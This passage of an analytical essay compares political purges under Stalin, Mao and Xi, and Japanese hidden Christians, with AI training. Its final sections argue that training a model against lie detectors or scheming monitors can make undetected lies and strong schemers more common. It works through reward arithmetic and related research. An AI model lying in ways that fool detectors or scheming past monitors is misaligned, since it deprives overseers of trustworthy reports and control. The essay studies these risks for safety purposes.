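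Neither man acted against Stalin while he lived. If they were hiding disagreement, fear kept it from having much effect for 15 years.

### Mao's critics and Mao's flatterer

The purge that followed China's Hundred Flowers campaign is the clearest case of one that targeted people for speaking candidly. In the spring of 1957 Mao Zedong urged people outside the party, especially intellectuals, to criticise how officials were running the country. The criticism grew sharper than the party could tolerate, and in June he reversed course. The party labelled about 550,000 people "rightists", by its later count, and many of them lost their jobs or went to labour camps. Historians disagree about whether Mao had planned a trap. He later boasted that he had lured snakes out of their holes, but he may have said so to hide a miscalculation.

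In this campaign the party treated criticism as a sign of disloyalty, so people who kept quiet had an advantage. But many critics were not disloyal. They had answered an official invitation, often because they wanted the party to govern better, and after Mao's death the party cleared almost all of them. Some workplaces also had quotas to fill and labelled people who had said very little. A purge like this removes loyal critics and spares quiet opponents, which raises the ratio of dissemblers to loyal people. But most victims were teachers, students, writers and minor officials, so the campaign had less effect on who surrounded Mao.

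Candour was dangerous for senior officials too. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward, the crash industrialisation drive that was leading to a catastrophic famine. Mao dismissed him and gave his job to Lin Biao, who went on to build a cult of Mao in the army. This gave officials who disagreed with Mao clear evidence that he would reward them for hiding it.

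The political scientist Victor Shih interprets Peng's fall differently in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Victor C. Shih* (2022). He gives it as an example of how Mao controlled China's senior leaders by playing them off against one another. In the 1950s, each of these leaders commanded a large network of officials who had served with them in the guerrilla wars. Both accounts can be true, because Peng was frank and was also a marshal with a following.

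Shih also describes an episode that doesn't fit the simplest version of the selection argument, in which a purge leaves only quiet officials or teaches the survivors to keep quiet. When Mao purged much of the leadership in 1966, he wanted to keep several veterans whom he liked or needed, including the foreign minister Chen Yi. In early 1967, these veterans attacked the Red Guard movement at a leadership meeting, which surprised even the premier, Zhou Enlai, and led Mao to purge them too.

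Lin Biao is the best-known official who may have successfully feigned loyalty. His name appeared on the foreword to the little red book of Mao's quotations, and in 1969 the party constitution named him Mao's successor. In September 1971 he died in a plane crash in Mongolia while apparently fleeing China. The party announced that he had plotted to assassinate Mao.

Lin's extravagant praise of Mao is weak evidence of his private opinions, since almost everyone near Mao praised him the same way. The break between them may have been recent. Their relations had deteriorated sharply in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Lin had good reason to expect a purge. Historians still dispute how much he knew of the plot, which the party attributed largely to his son. Lin may have concealed his hostility for a decade, or he may have been loyal until he became frightened, in which case Mao's loyalty checks in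 1966 had no hostility to detect.

### Xi's "two-faced" officials

Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has returned to Stalin's complaint about double-dealers. His party condemns "two-faced people", officials who profess loyalty in public and behave differently in private. When the party expelled Lu Wei, the former internet regulator, in 2018, its discipline commission called him a typical example. A court later jailed him for taking bribes, and in his case, as in many others under Xi, corruption and disloyalty are hard to separate.

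The military purges that began in 2023 reached officers whom Xi had picked himself. In October 2022 six officers took seats under him on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Xi removed one of them, the defence minister Li Shangfu, a year later. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, who had overseen political loyalty in the forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into the senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. That left one of the original six, Zhang Shengmin, who led the military's anti-corruption inspectors.

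If the charges of disloyalty are true, a decade of purges had still left disloyal men in the highest military posts, much as the selection argument predicts. Xi had vetted and promoted these officers, and had kept Zhang Youxia on past the usual retirement age. But the authorities have published little evidence, and other explanations fit at least as well. Corruption in military promotions and procurement was so widespread that investigators could probably have found something against most generals. Zhang was also the most powerful soldier in the country, which would make him a natural target even if he had never disagreed with Xi. Nothing in the public record shows that these men were more candid than the officers who kept their posts.

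In 2022, before this purge began, Shih said that all the new members of the party's top committee had reached their positions by supporting Xi's policies regardless of the policies' merits. This helps explain why Xi might struggle to tell who is loyal, since support that every candidate gives is almost useless for identifying the loyal ones.

### Rival accounts of who is left

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt argued that totalitarian regimes replace talented people, even sympathetic ones, with fools and crackpots, whose lack of intelligence is the best guarantee of their loyalty. This is almost the opposite of the selection argument, according to which survivors should be skilled at deception.

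*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) gives a reason a rational ruler might do this. A mediocre adviser is safer to keep than a capable one because he can't tell which plots are likely to succeed, so he doesn't know when betraying the ruler would benefit him. Threats don't solve the problem, because a ruler must survive a betrayal to punish the traitor. The weaker the ruler, the more competence he should be willing to give up for loyalty. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression gives a ruler more to lose if he falls, so he puts more weight on loyalty and makes worse decisions.

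If they are right, purges should leave fewer people who are good at hiding disloyalty, since hiding it for years takes judgement. The Red Army purge fits this account best, at least if early promotion really reflects competence. The survivors at the top of the Soviet party fit it badly, since Beria and Khrushchev were both capable. So does Zhou Enlai, who was also capable and outlasted all of Mao's purges.

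Shih argues that political weakness keeps an official safe. A ruler can't see loyalty, but can see a large following or a damaging record. After Lin's death, Mao filled the Politburo with junior radicals, a few veterans with little formal power, and former members of the Fourth Front Army, a force whose leaders had split from the party in the 1930s. In UC San Diego's interview *Coalitions of the Weak*, Shih says he found that dozens of generals whose files labeled them "counter-revolutionary splittists" had survived the Cultural Revolution and received some of the most powerful commands in China. Mao could destroy any of them by bringing up their past.

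These generals' disloyalty was on record rather than concealed, and Mao could trust them because of it. Shih says that nobody could challenge Mao even as his health and mind declined. The arrangement ended when Mao died in September 1976. Within a month, surviving leaders arrested his widow, Jiang Qing, and three of her allies. Li Xiannian, a Fourth Front Army veteran, helped plan the arrests. Weakness had deterred these men from challenging Mao without necessarily making them agree with him. Shih doubts that Xi has followed the same strategy. In 2022 Shih saw only one clearly weak figure on the top committee, Wang Huning, and thought Xi had mostly chosen men he trusted, three of them his former secretaries.

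Good connections protected some people. According to Khrushchev, Stalin never examined Kaminsky's accusation against Beria because he believed in Beria. But a patron's favour could end suddenly. With Stalin's backing, Ezhov rose faster than almost anyone in the party and directed the Terror, but he was executed by firing squad in 1940. Zhang Youxia lost Xi's favour even though their fathers had fought together.

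Luck may explain more than any of these. If the police had arrested 56% of the 1934 congress delegates by drawing lots, 858 would have escaped, and biographers could have found a talent in each of them that seemed to explain their survival. Timing also mattered, and skill at concealment had no effect on when Stalin had his fatal stroke. Khrushchev thought that if Stalin had lived a few more months, Molotov and his colleague Anastas Mikoyan would probably not have been alive to address the 1956 congress.

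Hindsight makes it harder to choose between these accounts, because an official could reveal that he had been hiding his views only if he lived long enough to turn on the ruler or his legacy. Nobody knows how many of the 98 executed Central Committee members would have done the same in 1956, so the survivors' later conduct cannot show that they were unusually deceptive. The record also leaves out officials who hid their views and never acted on them, whether they died in prison or retired with honors.

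The record of rulers has a similar gap. McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, argues that dictators who strip their allies of power tend to last longest, because purges break up the networks of trust that a coup requires. Stalin, one of the most familiar examples, held power for about three decades. But McGovern notes that the median dictator between 1946 and 2008 lasted only three and a half years, and that a purge raises the risk of a coup in the short term. A ruler whose officers overthrow him during his first purge never carries out a second. Histories of repeated purges are therefore mostly about rulers whose remaining officials did not rebel, and they probably understate how dangerous officials who survive a purge can be.

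## What officials who survive a purge learn

Selection alone can't create new dissemblers. In the invented court of 1,000 officials, 45 dissemblers and 60 open dissenters survived the first purge, and none of them changed their behavior. Suppose instead that half of those open dissenters become frightened and start acting loyal. The court then has 75 dissemblers, up from 50 before the purge. They make up 71% of the disloyal instead of 43%, and the next purge would catch 24% of the disloyal instead of 39%.

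Hiding is only one of the ways in which a frightened official might change.

| Response to a purge | What he privately wants | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Hides his views | The same as before | Acts loyal in public, but is disloyal when he thinks nobody will notice |
| Gives up disloyal acts out of fear | The same as before | Nothing disloyal, for as long as the fear lasts |
| Comes to believe | What the ruler wants | Acts loyal and means it |
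| Turns against the ruler in self-defence | To remove the ruler before the ruler removes him | Acts loyal until he is ready to strike |

A loyalty check that relies on what officials say would probably pass all four of these men.

### Hiding one's views

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explained why people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. A person's private preference is what they would choose if nobody were watching, and their public preference is what they tell other people they want. The two differ when honesty is dangerous. But Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike lying, some more than others.

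Speaking honestly becomes safer as more people do it, because a government can punish one critic more easily than a million. Each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of open opposition at which the discomfort of lying outweighs the danger of speaking.

An example of the kind Kuran uses shows how thresholds can produce sudden change. Ten officials privately want the ruler gone. One will speak out whatever happens. Two will speak once there are two open critics, and the other seven are waiting for three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. At first, only one official speaks. Now suppose one of the pair waiting for two critics becomes slightly braver and needs only one. He speaks, which brings in the other member of the pair, then the man waiting for three, and so on until nine of the ten openly oppose the ruler, though nobody's opinion of him had to change. If the other member of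 the pair had been waiting for three critics, only two officials would have spoken out.

A purge interrupts this process by removing the man who speaks out and making everyone else more cautious. Nine officials still want the ruler gone, but none of them says so.

Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, when communist governments that had looked stable fell within months. Weekly protests in the East German city of Leipzig grew from about a thousand people in early September to roughly 70,000 on 9 October. The police did not shoot that night, so protest looked safer, and far more people came in the following weeks. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Kuran cites a poll taken shortly afterwards in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

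The theory is hard to test, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance and later testimony is unreliable. *Now out of never*, a summary of Kuran's article on 1989 on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, mentions that people who join late go on to present themselves as long-standing opponents. Some East Germans who said they had always hated the regime may have made up their minds only in October 1989.

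The best measurement of people starting to hide their views after a purge comes from a national survey that happened to be partway through its Shanghai interviews in September 2006, when the party dismissed the city's popular party chief, Chen Liangyu, and accused him of corruption. Foreign media mostly treated the dismissal as an attack by China's leader, Hu Jintao, on a rival faction. Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Lying or Believing*, compared 119 residents interviewed before the announcement with 281 interviewed after it, and used answers from other provinces to account for nationwide changes.

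Three of the survey's questions were almost directly about loyalty, such as whether following the government can never be wrong. Three others measured it indirectly by asking how happy people were, whether the courts always agree with the government on major cases, and which group had gained most in the past decade. After the purge, support rose by up to 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers usually differ) on the direct questions but fell by 0.5 to 0.6 on the indirect ones. The purge had removed almost none of the people who might have been surveyed, so a change in who was left to interview can't explain the gap.

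Happiness is a loose measure of political support, and a resident could have been sad to lose Chen while sincerely backing the government. Jiang and Yang therefore compared individuals' answers. After the purge, people who gave gloomier indirect answers than expected also professed more support than expected, a pattern that was not clear before it. People also professed more support to older interviewers, who were easier to mistake for agents of the state. These patterns fit fear better than sadness, but they are not conclusive because the survey had only 400 respondents in Shanghai.

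The gap was widest among the wealthy, the university-educated, daily internet users and public employees. Private-sector workers also lost faith but didn't start professing more support, perhaps because they depended less on the state. People in their fifties, who had grown up during the Cultural Revolution, also had an especially wide gap, which suggests that a lesson from one purge can last decades. Officials should have even more reason than ordinary residents to hide their views, though the results for party members were too imprecise to show that they hid them more.

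Chen's dismissal also seems to have reduced people's actual loyalty, though a ruler who read only their direct answers would have concluded that loyalty had risen.

Many people who dislike a government do nothing about it. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys* used list experiments, in which people see several statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. One group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. Support for the CCP was above 90% when researchers asked directly, but between 50% and 70% with lists. Fear of repression also kept some 40% of citizens from joining anti-regime protests. These figures describe ordinary conditions, so they don't show how much a purge increases concealment.

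### Acting as a craft

If people can learn to hide their views, they can presumably get better at it. *The Captive Mind* (Milosz, 1953) describes how intellectuals in communist Eastern Europe learned to act a part in the street, at the office and even in their own rooms. They weighed every word because even a badly timed smile or a taste for the wrong necktie could arouse suspicion. Milosz wrote that a visitor from the East was shocked to find people in the West relaxed.

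Miłosz called this practice Ketman, a word he took from the French diplomat Arthur de Gobineau, who had described how religious dissenters in Persia hid their beliefs. In a passage that the essayist Roger Sandall quotes, Gobineau wrote that a believer should keep quiet about his convictions if he can, but has to lie when silence would amount to a confession. A ruler who treats silence as suspicious can therefore turn discreet people into practised liars.

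Some of what these people hid was harmless. One of Miłosz's characters is a scientist who recites the party line at congresses so that he can do honest research in his laboratory. Miłosz later agreed that his book, *The Captive Mind*, had described something untypical of Poland. A 1999 *Partisan Review* essay, also titled *The Captive Mind*, argues that he conceded too much and that the simpler kinds of role-playing were a mass practice.

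Oleg Kharkhordin, in *The Collective and the Individual in Russia* (1999), treats dissimulation as a practice that Soviet citizens learned, not a talent that some people happen to have, as the selection argument assumes. Party rituals made communists examine themselves in front of their comrades, much as Orthodox Christians had once done penance in public. Colleagues also watched one another, so surveillance did not depend on a distant superior. Everyone who judged others saw what gave people away and could correct it in himself. Many people also had to be careful at home. The New York Sun's *Life Under A Tyrant's Thumb*, a review of Orlando Figes's history of private life under Stalin, reports that three quarters of the people of Moscow and Leningrad lived in communal apartments in the mid-1930s and were afraid to discuss politics with their neighbours.

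### Coming to believe

The historian Jochen Hellbeck read private diaries from the Stalin years and found people who were trying to become sincere communists. His book *Revolution on My Mind* (2006) concentrates on four of them. Sheila Fitzpatrick's *Tear Off the Masks!* studies how Soviet citizens presented themselves in petitions, denunciations and official autobiographies. Her subjects learned to "speak Bolshevik" because their careers depended on it, and the most fluent were professional con men.

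Like the people in Fitzpatrick's book, Stepan Podlubny hid his background, but he also wanted to be loyal. He was the son of a kulak, the party's name for a wealthier peasant, and he concealed this to get into a factory school in Moscow. The secret police recruited him to unmask people with backgrounds like his. A party commission that discovered his secret would have called him a double-dealer. But in his diary he was working to rid himself of the habits of a "useless person" and become the new Soviet man. When he doubted the official reasons for the arrests that began in 1934, he blamed his doubts on his class background.

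Zinaida Denisevskaya, a provincial schoolteacher, was repelled by the Bolsheviks when they took power. By 1931 she was marching in a Labour Day parade and rejoicing at being "a drop in the sea". When the police later arrested some of her colleagues at an agricultural research station, she struggled to believe the charges and wrote that she was forcing herself to overlook petty details. Her belief took effort, and fear and loneliness may both have contributed to it, but she was not pretending to anyone.

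The playwright Alexander Afinogenov lost his party membership during the Terror, expected to be arrested, and searched for the fault in himself. After the party readmitted him in 1938, he still supported the purges and wrote that he was grateful for the ordeal. Leonid Potemkin, a mining engineer who later became a deputy minister, filled his diary with plans to improve himself physically and morally.

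The diarists may have expected the police to read what they wrote. Hellbeck answers that they also recorded doubts that would have incriminated them. This is a good reply to the suspicion that they were lying, but it doesn't refute Kharkhordin's argument. Someone who has spent years confessing his faults to his comrades may use the same phrases when he is alone with a notebook, without meaning to deceive anyone.

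Miłosz thought this could happen to actors too. After playing a part for long enough, he wrote, a man "can no longer differentiate his true self from the self he simulates", and even close friends end up talking to each other in party slogans. Brewminate's *Ketman and Doublethink* interprets Ketman as a practice that deceives the deceiver as much as his audience. If so, people who hide their views can come to believe what they pretend to believe, and a ruler who forces people to perform loyalty will eventually get some real loyalty.

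Someone who comes to believe in the regime can also lose that belief. At the height of the Terror, Podlubny's origins became public. The Communist youth organisation expelled him, and a court sentenced his mother to eight years for concealing her social background. Podlubny, who had once written that starving peasants should be left to die if they were too weak-willed to survive, now called Stalin "our Russian Nero".

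Four diarists can't show how common sincere conversion was, and people with dangerous opinions had a strong reason not to keep a diary. One who did, the peasant Andrei Arzhilovsky, went to prison twice before the authorities shot him. Fitzpatrick says that her subjects' inner lives are not her concern, so her evidence doesn't contradict Hellbeck's. In *Models of Selfhood and Subjectivity*, Chatterjee and Petrone (2008) show that historians first studied how citizens used Soviet norms pragmatically, then how citizens tried to make their inner selves match those norms, and later the compromises people made at home. The division between a false public self and a true private one may be too neat. Fitzpatrick says in the London Review of Books that Alexei Yurchak, an anthropologist who studied the last Soviet generation, rejects it because his informants regarded socialist values as their own.

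### The same test for two centuries

Unlike Soviet officials, Japan's Christians could be sure what the next check would look for. The shogunate, Japan's military government, banned Christianity throughout the country in 1614, partly because it suspected converts of serving foreign powers. From the late 1620s, officials in Nagasaki ordered people to tread on an image of Christ or the Virgin Mary, and this became a yearly routine. Officials presumed that anyone who refused was a Christian.

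At first the test worked well, because believers thought treading on the image was a grave sin. Some refused and died, and many others gave up their faith. But some trod on the image, then went home and prayed for forgiveness, using a guide to contrition that missionaries had written for Christians without a priest to hear their confession. They registered at Buddhist temples, as the law required, baptised their own children and taught them to do the same. The shogunate executed the last priest in the country in 1644.

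In March 1865, villagers from Urakami, near Nagasaki, visited a church that French missionaries had just built for foreigners and told the priest, Bernard Petitjean, that they shared his faith. Tens of thousands of hidden Christians eventually came to light. Officials had stopped ordering people to tread on Christian images in the late 1850s, but Christianity was still illegal, and the government deported more than 3,000 Urakami villagers before it lifted the ban in 1873.

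People who know a test in advance can prepare for it, and if it never changes they can also prepare their children. Once the Christians had decided that God would forgive them for treading on the image, the test showed only whether a person was willing to do it. Officials could repeat it every year without learning anything more about what people believed.

Selection also contributed to this. Families who could not bring themselves to tread on the image died out, fled or gave up the religion, so the Christians of 1865 were descended from people who could. They inherited a set of instructions rather than a talent for lying.

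The persecution as a whole achieved more than the test did. Japan had perhaps 300,000 Christians in the early 17th century, several times as many as emerged after 1865. Officials didn't always want to find those who remained in hiding. In 1805 they identified about 5,000 suspects on the Amakusa islands, chose to treat them as followers of an odd local creed, and let them off once they had recanted. Hiding also changed the religion. Many families had added Buddhist and Shinto customs to it, at first as a disguise, but grew into them much as Miłosz's actors grew into their parts. When the religion became legal, many of these families preferred their own rites to those of the Catholic Church.

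### Turning against the ruler in self-defence

A purge can also make loyal officials disloyal. Francisco Macías Nguema ruled Equatorial Guinea for a decade and, according to a report that Goldring and Matthews cite, had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew Teodoro Obiang Nguema, the deputy defence minister, feared that he would be next. In 1979 he overthrew Macías and had him shot. Obiang may have been loyal a few years earlier, so a loyalty check then might have found nothing.

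Goldring and Matthews write that leaders who execute challengers "often" face coups or assassination attempts, but they give no rate and no comparison with leaders who spared their challengers. Even a high rate would not by itself show that executions cause coups, because rulers who already face plots have more reason to execute people. On the other hand, if rulers mostly purge when their officers are too weak to retaliate, as Sudduth found, recorded purges will look safer than purges in general.

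Executions might also deter. Matthews accepts that they can signal a ruler's strength. Baturo and Olar, who study how autocrats manage their subordinates, agree that some rulers are better off after purging people who threatened them.

Leniency also has risks. In Angola in the 1970s, President Agostinho Neto expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, from the Politburo but left him free until a hearing on further punishment. Alves launched a coup before the hearing. It failed, but his men killed seven senior hostages, and Neto then had him executed. Obiang is the better example of a purge that created an enemy, because Alves was already leading a rival faction before his expulsion, and the purge probably hurried him into rebellion rather than making him disloyal.

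An official who turns on the ruler out of fear has to hide it until he is ready to act, so he becomes one more official hiding disloyalty, even if he had never hidden anything before. He may not need to hide it for long, or very well.

### Telling selection from learning

Officials may be more guarded after a purge because it removed the candid ones or because it frightened them into hiding their views. One way to tell which would be to study a ministry that lost nobody while its staff watched a purge in a neighboring ministry. If its officials became more guarded, they must have learned to be, since none were removed. The Shanghai survey comes close to this design, although it covered residents instead of officials and interviewed different people before and after.

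A surprise check would also help, because people who have only rehearsed answers to a familiar test should do badly on a new one, while gifted liars should do well on both. Informers exposed several groups of Japanese Christians who had passed the familiar test by treading on the images every year. The comparison is less useful when people have learned to be careful about everything, as Miłosz's actors had, because they might pass the surprise check as easily as a born liar.

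Records of the same officials over time would be the most direct evidence of whether selection or learning explains the silence after a purge. Under selection, the survivors were already quiet beforehand, whereas under learning, some of them used to speak up and stopped. In the invented court, 30 of the 75 dissemblers would appear as critics in the minutes of earlier meetings. But minutes couldn't show whether a critic who fell silent was hiding his views, had given up acting on them, or had changed his mind. For that, a historian would need writing from both before and after the purge that the official never expected the ruler to see, such as a diary or letters to a trusted friend.

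## How training a model differs from removing people

A purge removes some officials and frightens others into changing. In training, developers repeatedly adjust a single AI model rather than removing anyone, which makes some of its possible responses to a question more likely and others less likely. The simplest mathematical account of training still has the same form as the arithmetic of a purge.

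### The reward formula

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning want high rewards, but they usually don't want the model to change beyond recognition. They therefore often add a KL penalty, which keeps its behaviour close to that of an earlier reference model. Training then tries to maximise:

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its original one, then averages over the responses the new model gives. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β penalizes change more heavily.

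Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model for this target follows a simple rule:

new probability = original probability × exp(R/β) ÷ Z

R is the response's reward, exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the best point, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so reward minus β times the logarithm must be the same for every response. Rearranging that gives the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula holds whether the reward comes from human ratings or from an automatic check.

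In a purge, a group's new share of the court is its old share times its survival rate, divided by the whole court's survival rate. In training, exp(R/β) replaces the survival rate. Biologists describe natural selection with the same kind of rule, called a replicator equation, in which types that do better than average become more common. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives a version that multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its payoff in every round. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes Bayes' rule for updating beliefs as an especially simple case of the replicator equation.

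Suppose 90% of a model's answers are honest, 9% are lies that a detector catches, and 1% are lies that the detector misses. An honest answer earns a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a caught lie −1, as in the experiment in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. The undetected lie earns the most because raters are assumed to prefer it to the truth.

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the honest share by 2.72, the undetected lies by 7.39 and the caught lies by 0.37. Dividing each result by their total gives the second row of the table, and smaller values of β give the other rows.

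| | Honest answers | Undetected lies | Caught lies | All lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 96% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| β = 0.5 | 92% | 8% | under 1% | 8% |
| β = 0.2 | 38% | 62% | almost 0% | 62% |
| β = 0.1 | under 1% | over 99% | almost 0% | over 99% |

Training with a strong penalty more than halves lying, even though undetected lies triple. If the penalty is weak, the model lies six times as often as before training. A developer who counted only caught lies would see an improvement in every row. Undetected lies become more common than honest answers when β falls to about 0.22. With no penalty, the optimal model gives only the highest-reward response, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse.

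### What a hidden lie earns

The best an official can get from a purge is to keep his post, so one who hides his disloyalty from the detector does no better than a loyal official it clears. In the training example, by contrast, an undetected lie gets a higher reward than an honest answer.

If an undetected lie instead earned 1, the same as an honest answer, there would still be 90 honest answers for each undetected lie at every value of β, so undetected lies could never exceed one answer in 91, or 1.1%. A developer would get the same 1.1% by using the detector as a filter, throwing away each flagged answer and having the unchanged model write another.

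A ruler would have to keep every dissembler and remove more than 99% of his loyal officials to match the result at β = 0.2. Dissemblers in the invented court could become more common relative to loyal officials only if the detector flagged them less often than it flagged loyal officials. But training can make hidden lies more common relative to honest answers even if the detector never flags an honest answer, as long as the lies earn a higher reward.

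Some rulers do reward people for hiding what they think. Promoting flatterers, as Mao promoted Lin Biao, is closer to the training example than merely sparing them.

A detector that makes mistakes at random is less of a problem than one with a blind spot. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied GRPO, a widely used algorithm that has a model write several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. In their mathematical model, an automatic grader sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones. Wrong answers die out if the grader rejects them more often than right ones, and take over if it rejects them less often. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, its accuracy switched from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

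This is the same condition as in the purge arithmetic. On the better side of that boundary, grading errors slow learning but don't change the final result. But this analysis assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be marked correct, so it leaves out wrong answers that are especially good at fooling the grader. If one type reliably fools the grader, training can reward it every time it appears.

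### Why rare lies may not spread

The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly, and real training may stop well short of that. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) explains that the replicator equation is also an idealisation. Ordinary gradient ascent pushes each response in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward, so rare responses get little push even when their reward is high.

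In the worked example, the average reward before training is 0.83. Leaving aside the KL penalty, honest answers get a push of 0.9 × 0.17, or about 0.15, and undetected lies get 0.01 × 1.17, or about 0.01. Honest answers therefore increase their lead at first, even though an undetected lie earns twice the reward. Undetected lies start to catch up only when caught lies are about as rare as they are. With the same detector and rewards, a short training run could therefore produce an honest model and a longer run could produce a deceptive one.

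The result also depends on how common undetected lies are at the start. If they began at one in a million instead of 1%, their share after training would be less than 0.02%, according to the formula at β = 0.2. Rad and colleagues note that training of this kind cannot reward a response the model never produces. Likewise, a purge can't select for dissemblers if there are none.

### One model, many rounds and a way back

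When a ruler dismisses one official, the characters of the others don't change, though they may become more careful. A model's responses all come from the same weights, so an adjustment that makes one lie less likely can also affect lies the detector has never seen. Training might weaken lying in general, or it might teach the model to lie in a different style. The formula covers neither possibility because it treats each response separately.

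Training can nevertheless act like selection inside a single model. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. At first the model used each character about half the time.

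The researchers then trained the model on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. It had not lost the ability to answer them, since it still did so when they were labelled A. A developer who tested it only on questions labelled A would have missed this drop.

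Barzdukas and colleagues built the two characters into the model, so their experiment shows that this kind of selection can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. They also analysed a simplified version mathematically and found that, if two characters earn the same top reward, the more common one becomes even more common. In a purge, by contrast, two groups with equal survival rates keep the same ratio. When hidden lies earn no more reward than honesty, ordinary training may therefore favour whichever is already more common, which in the worked example is honesty.

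Training also has far more rounds. The Soviet party carried out a few membership checks in the 1930s, whereas the model in the lie-detector experiment wrote 150,000 responses during training. If the KL penalty always measures change from the original model, extra rounds bring the model closer to the formula's result but not beyond it. If developers reset the reference to the newest model after each round, the effects multiply. Five such rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.2, which would raise undetected lies from 1% to 62%.

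Developers have two advantages over rulers. They can save copies of a model during training, return to an earlier one, and repeat the training without the detector to compare the results. Nobody can make the same comparison for the purges by rerunning the events of 1937 without Ezhov. Developers can also sometimes check whether a model is lying without relying on the detector. In the lie-detector experiment, each question came with the relevant facts, so another AI model could check whether an answer contradicted them, and its judgments agreed with human ones 91% of the time. Outside such experiments, a developer may have no better way to find a lie than the detector.

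### Discarding a model or training it further

If a detector flags a model as misaligned, meaning that it doesn't behave as its developers intend, the developers can penalise it and keep training, or discard it and start again. Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) that these choices lead to very different results.

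He imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, of which only 10% produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and picks another idea at random, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, this takes five or six training runs.

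Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, and every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes. MacDermott expects training to make the small change needed to pass and leave the misalignment in place. Almost every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would be about 10%, the same as without a test. He accepts that his expectation about training is a guess, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

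In his analogy, two people each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the test, and the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT.

MacDermott's 50% depends on the test being good and on enough of the ideas being good. He calculates that if only 1% of models were aligned, and they were twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding the failures would raise the chance that a model is aligned to only 2%. Developers also use earlier scores to choose what to try next, so they can gradually fit their methods to a test they never train on, though he thinks this is a much smaller problem in practice.

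One commenter objected that the ideas on the list will tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that a fifth of them work and that none do. The average is still 10%, but discarding models until one passes now gives only a 35% chance of an aligned model. If either all of them work or none do, with the same average, the chance falls back to 10%, because when none work the developer keeps going until a misaligned model passes. A sensible developer would treat a long run of failures as a reason to stop.

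A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on a test can make aligned models more common in the first place. A weak model may be unable to fake the test, so early training might give it good values that last as it becomes more capable. The reply uses Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds that any model is aligned × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

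In MacDermott's example this is 1/9 × 9, or even odds. If training on the test ruined it, so that every model passed, the last term would fall from 9 to 1. The developer would still do better than MacDermott's 50% if training made more than half of all models aligned. That is possible, but it would be a large improvement on 10%, and the reply offers no experiment in which it happened. The reply's point about cost is stronger. If a training run costs $10 billion, a company may be willing to discard only a few, and it should use the failures to work out which ideas are bad instead of picking the next one at random.

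*When should we train against a scheming monitor* comes closest to the arithmetic of a purge. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models (about 30% in its example), weak schemers that a monitor catches (about 60%), and strong schemers that it misses (about 10%). The effect of using the monitor depends on what happens to the weak schemers.

| What happens to the weak schemers | Aligned | Weak schemers | Strong schemers |
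|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| The developer discards them and tries again | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Training turns them all into strong schemers | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Training turns them all into aligned models | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The post recommends training against the monitor only if it doesn't increase the chance of a strong schemer. In this example, training would have to do as well as the last row, tripling the number of aligned models per strong schemer. This standard is so strict that even discarding fails it. The standard makes sense if developers would never deploy a model they had caught scheming, because then only strong schemers are dangerous. But a company that would deploy a weak schemer anyway might reasonably prefer the second row to the first.

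A purge discards the officials it expels, and the ruler tries again with recruits. Its effect on the officials who stay is more like training. Some learn to hide their disloyalty, as in the third row, and a few become sincerely loyal, as in the fourth.

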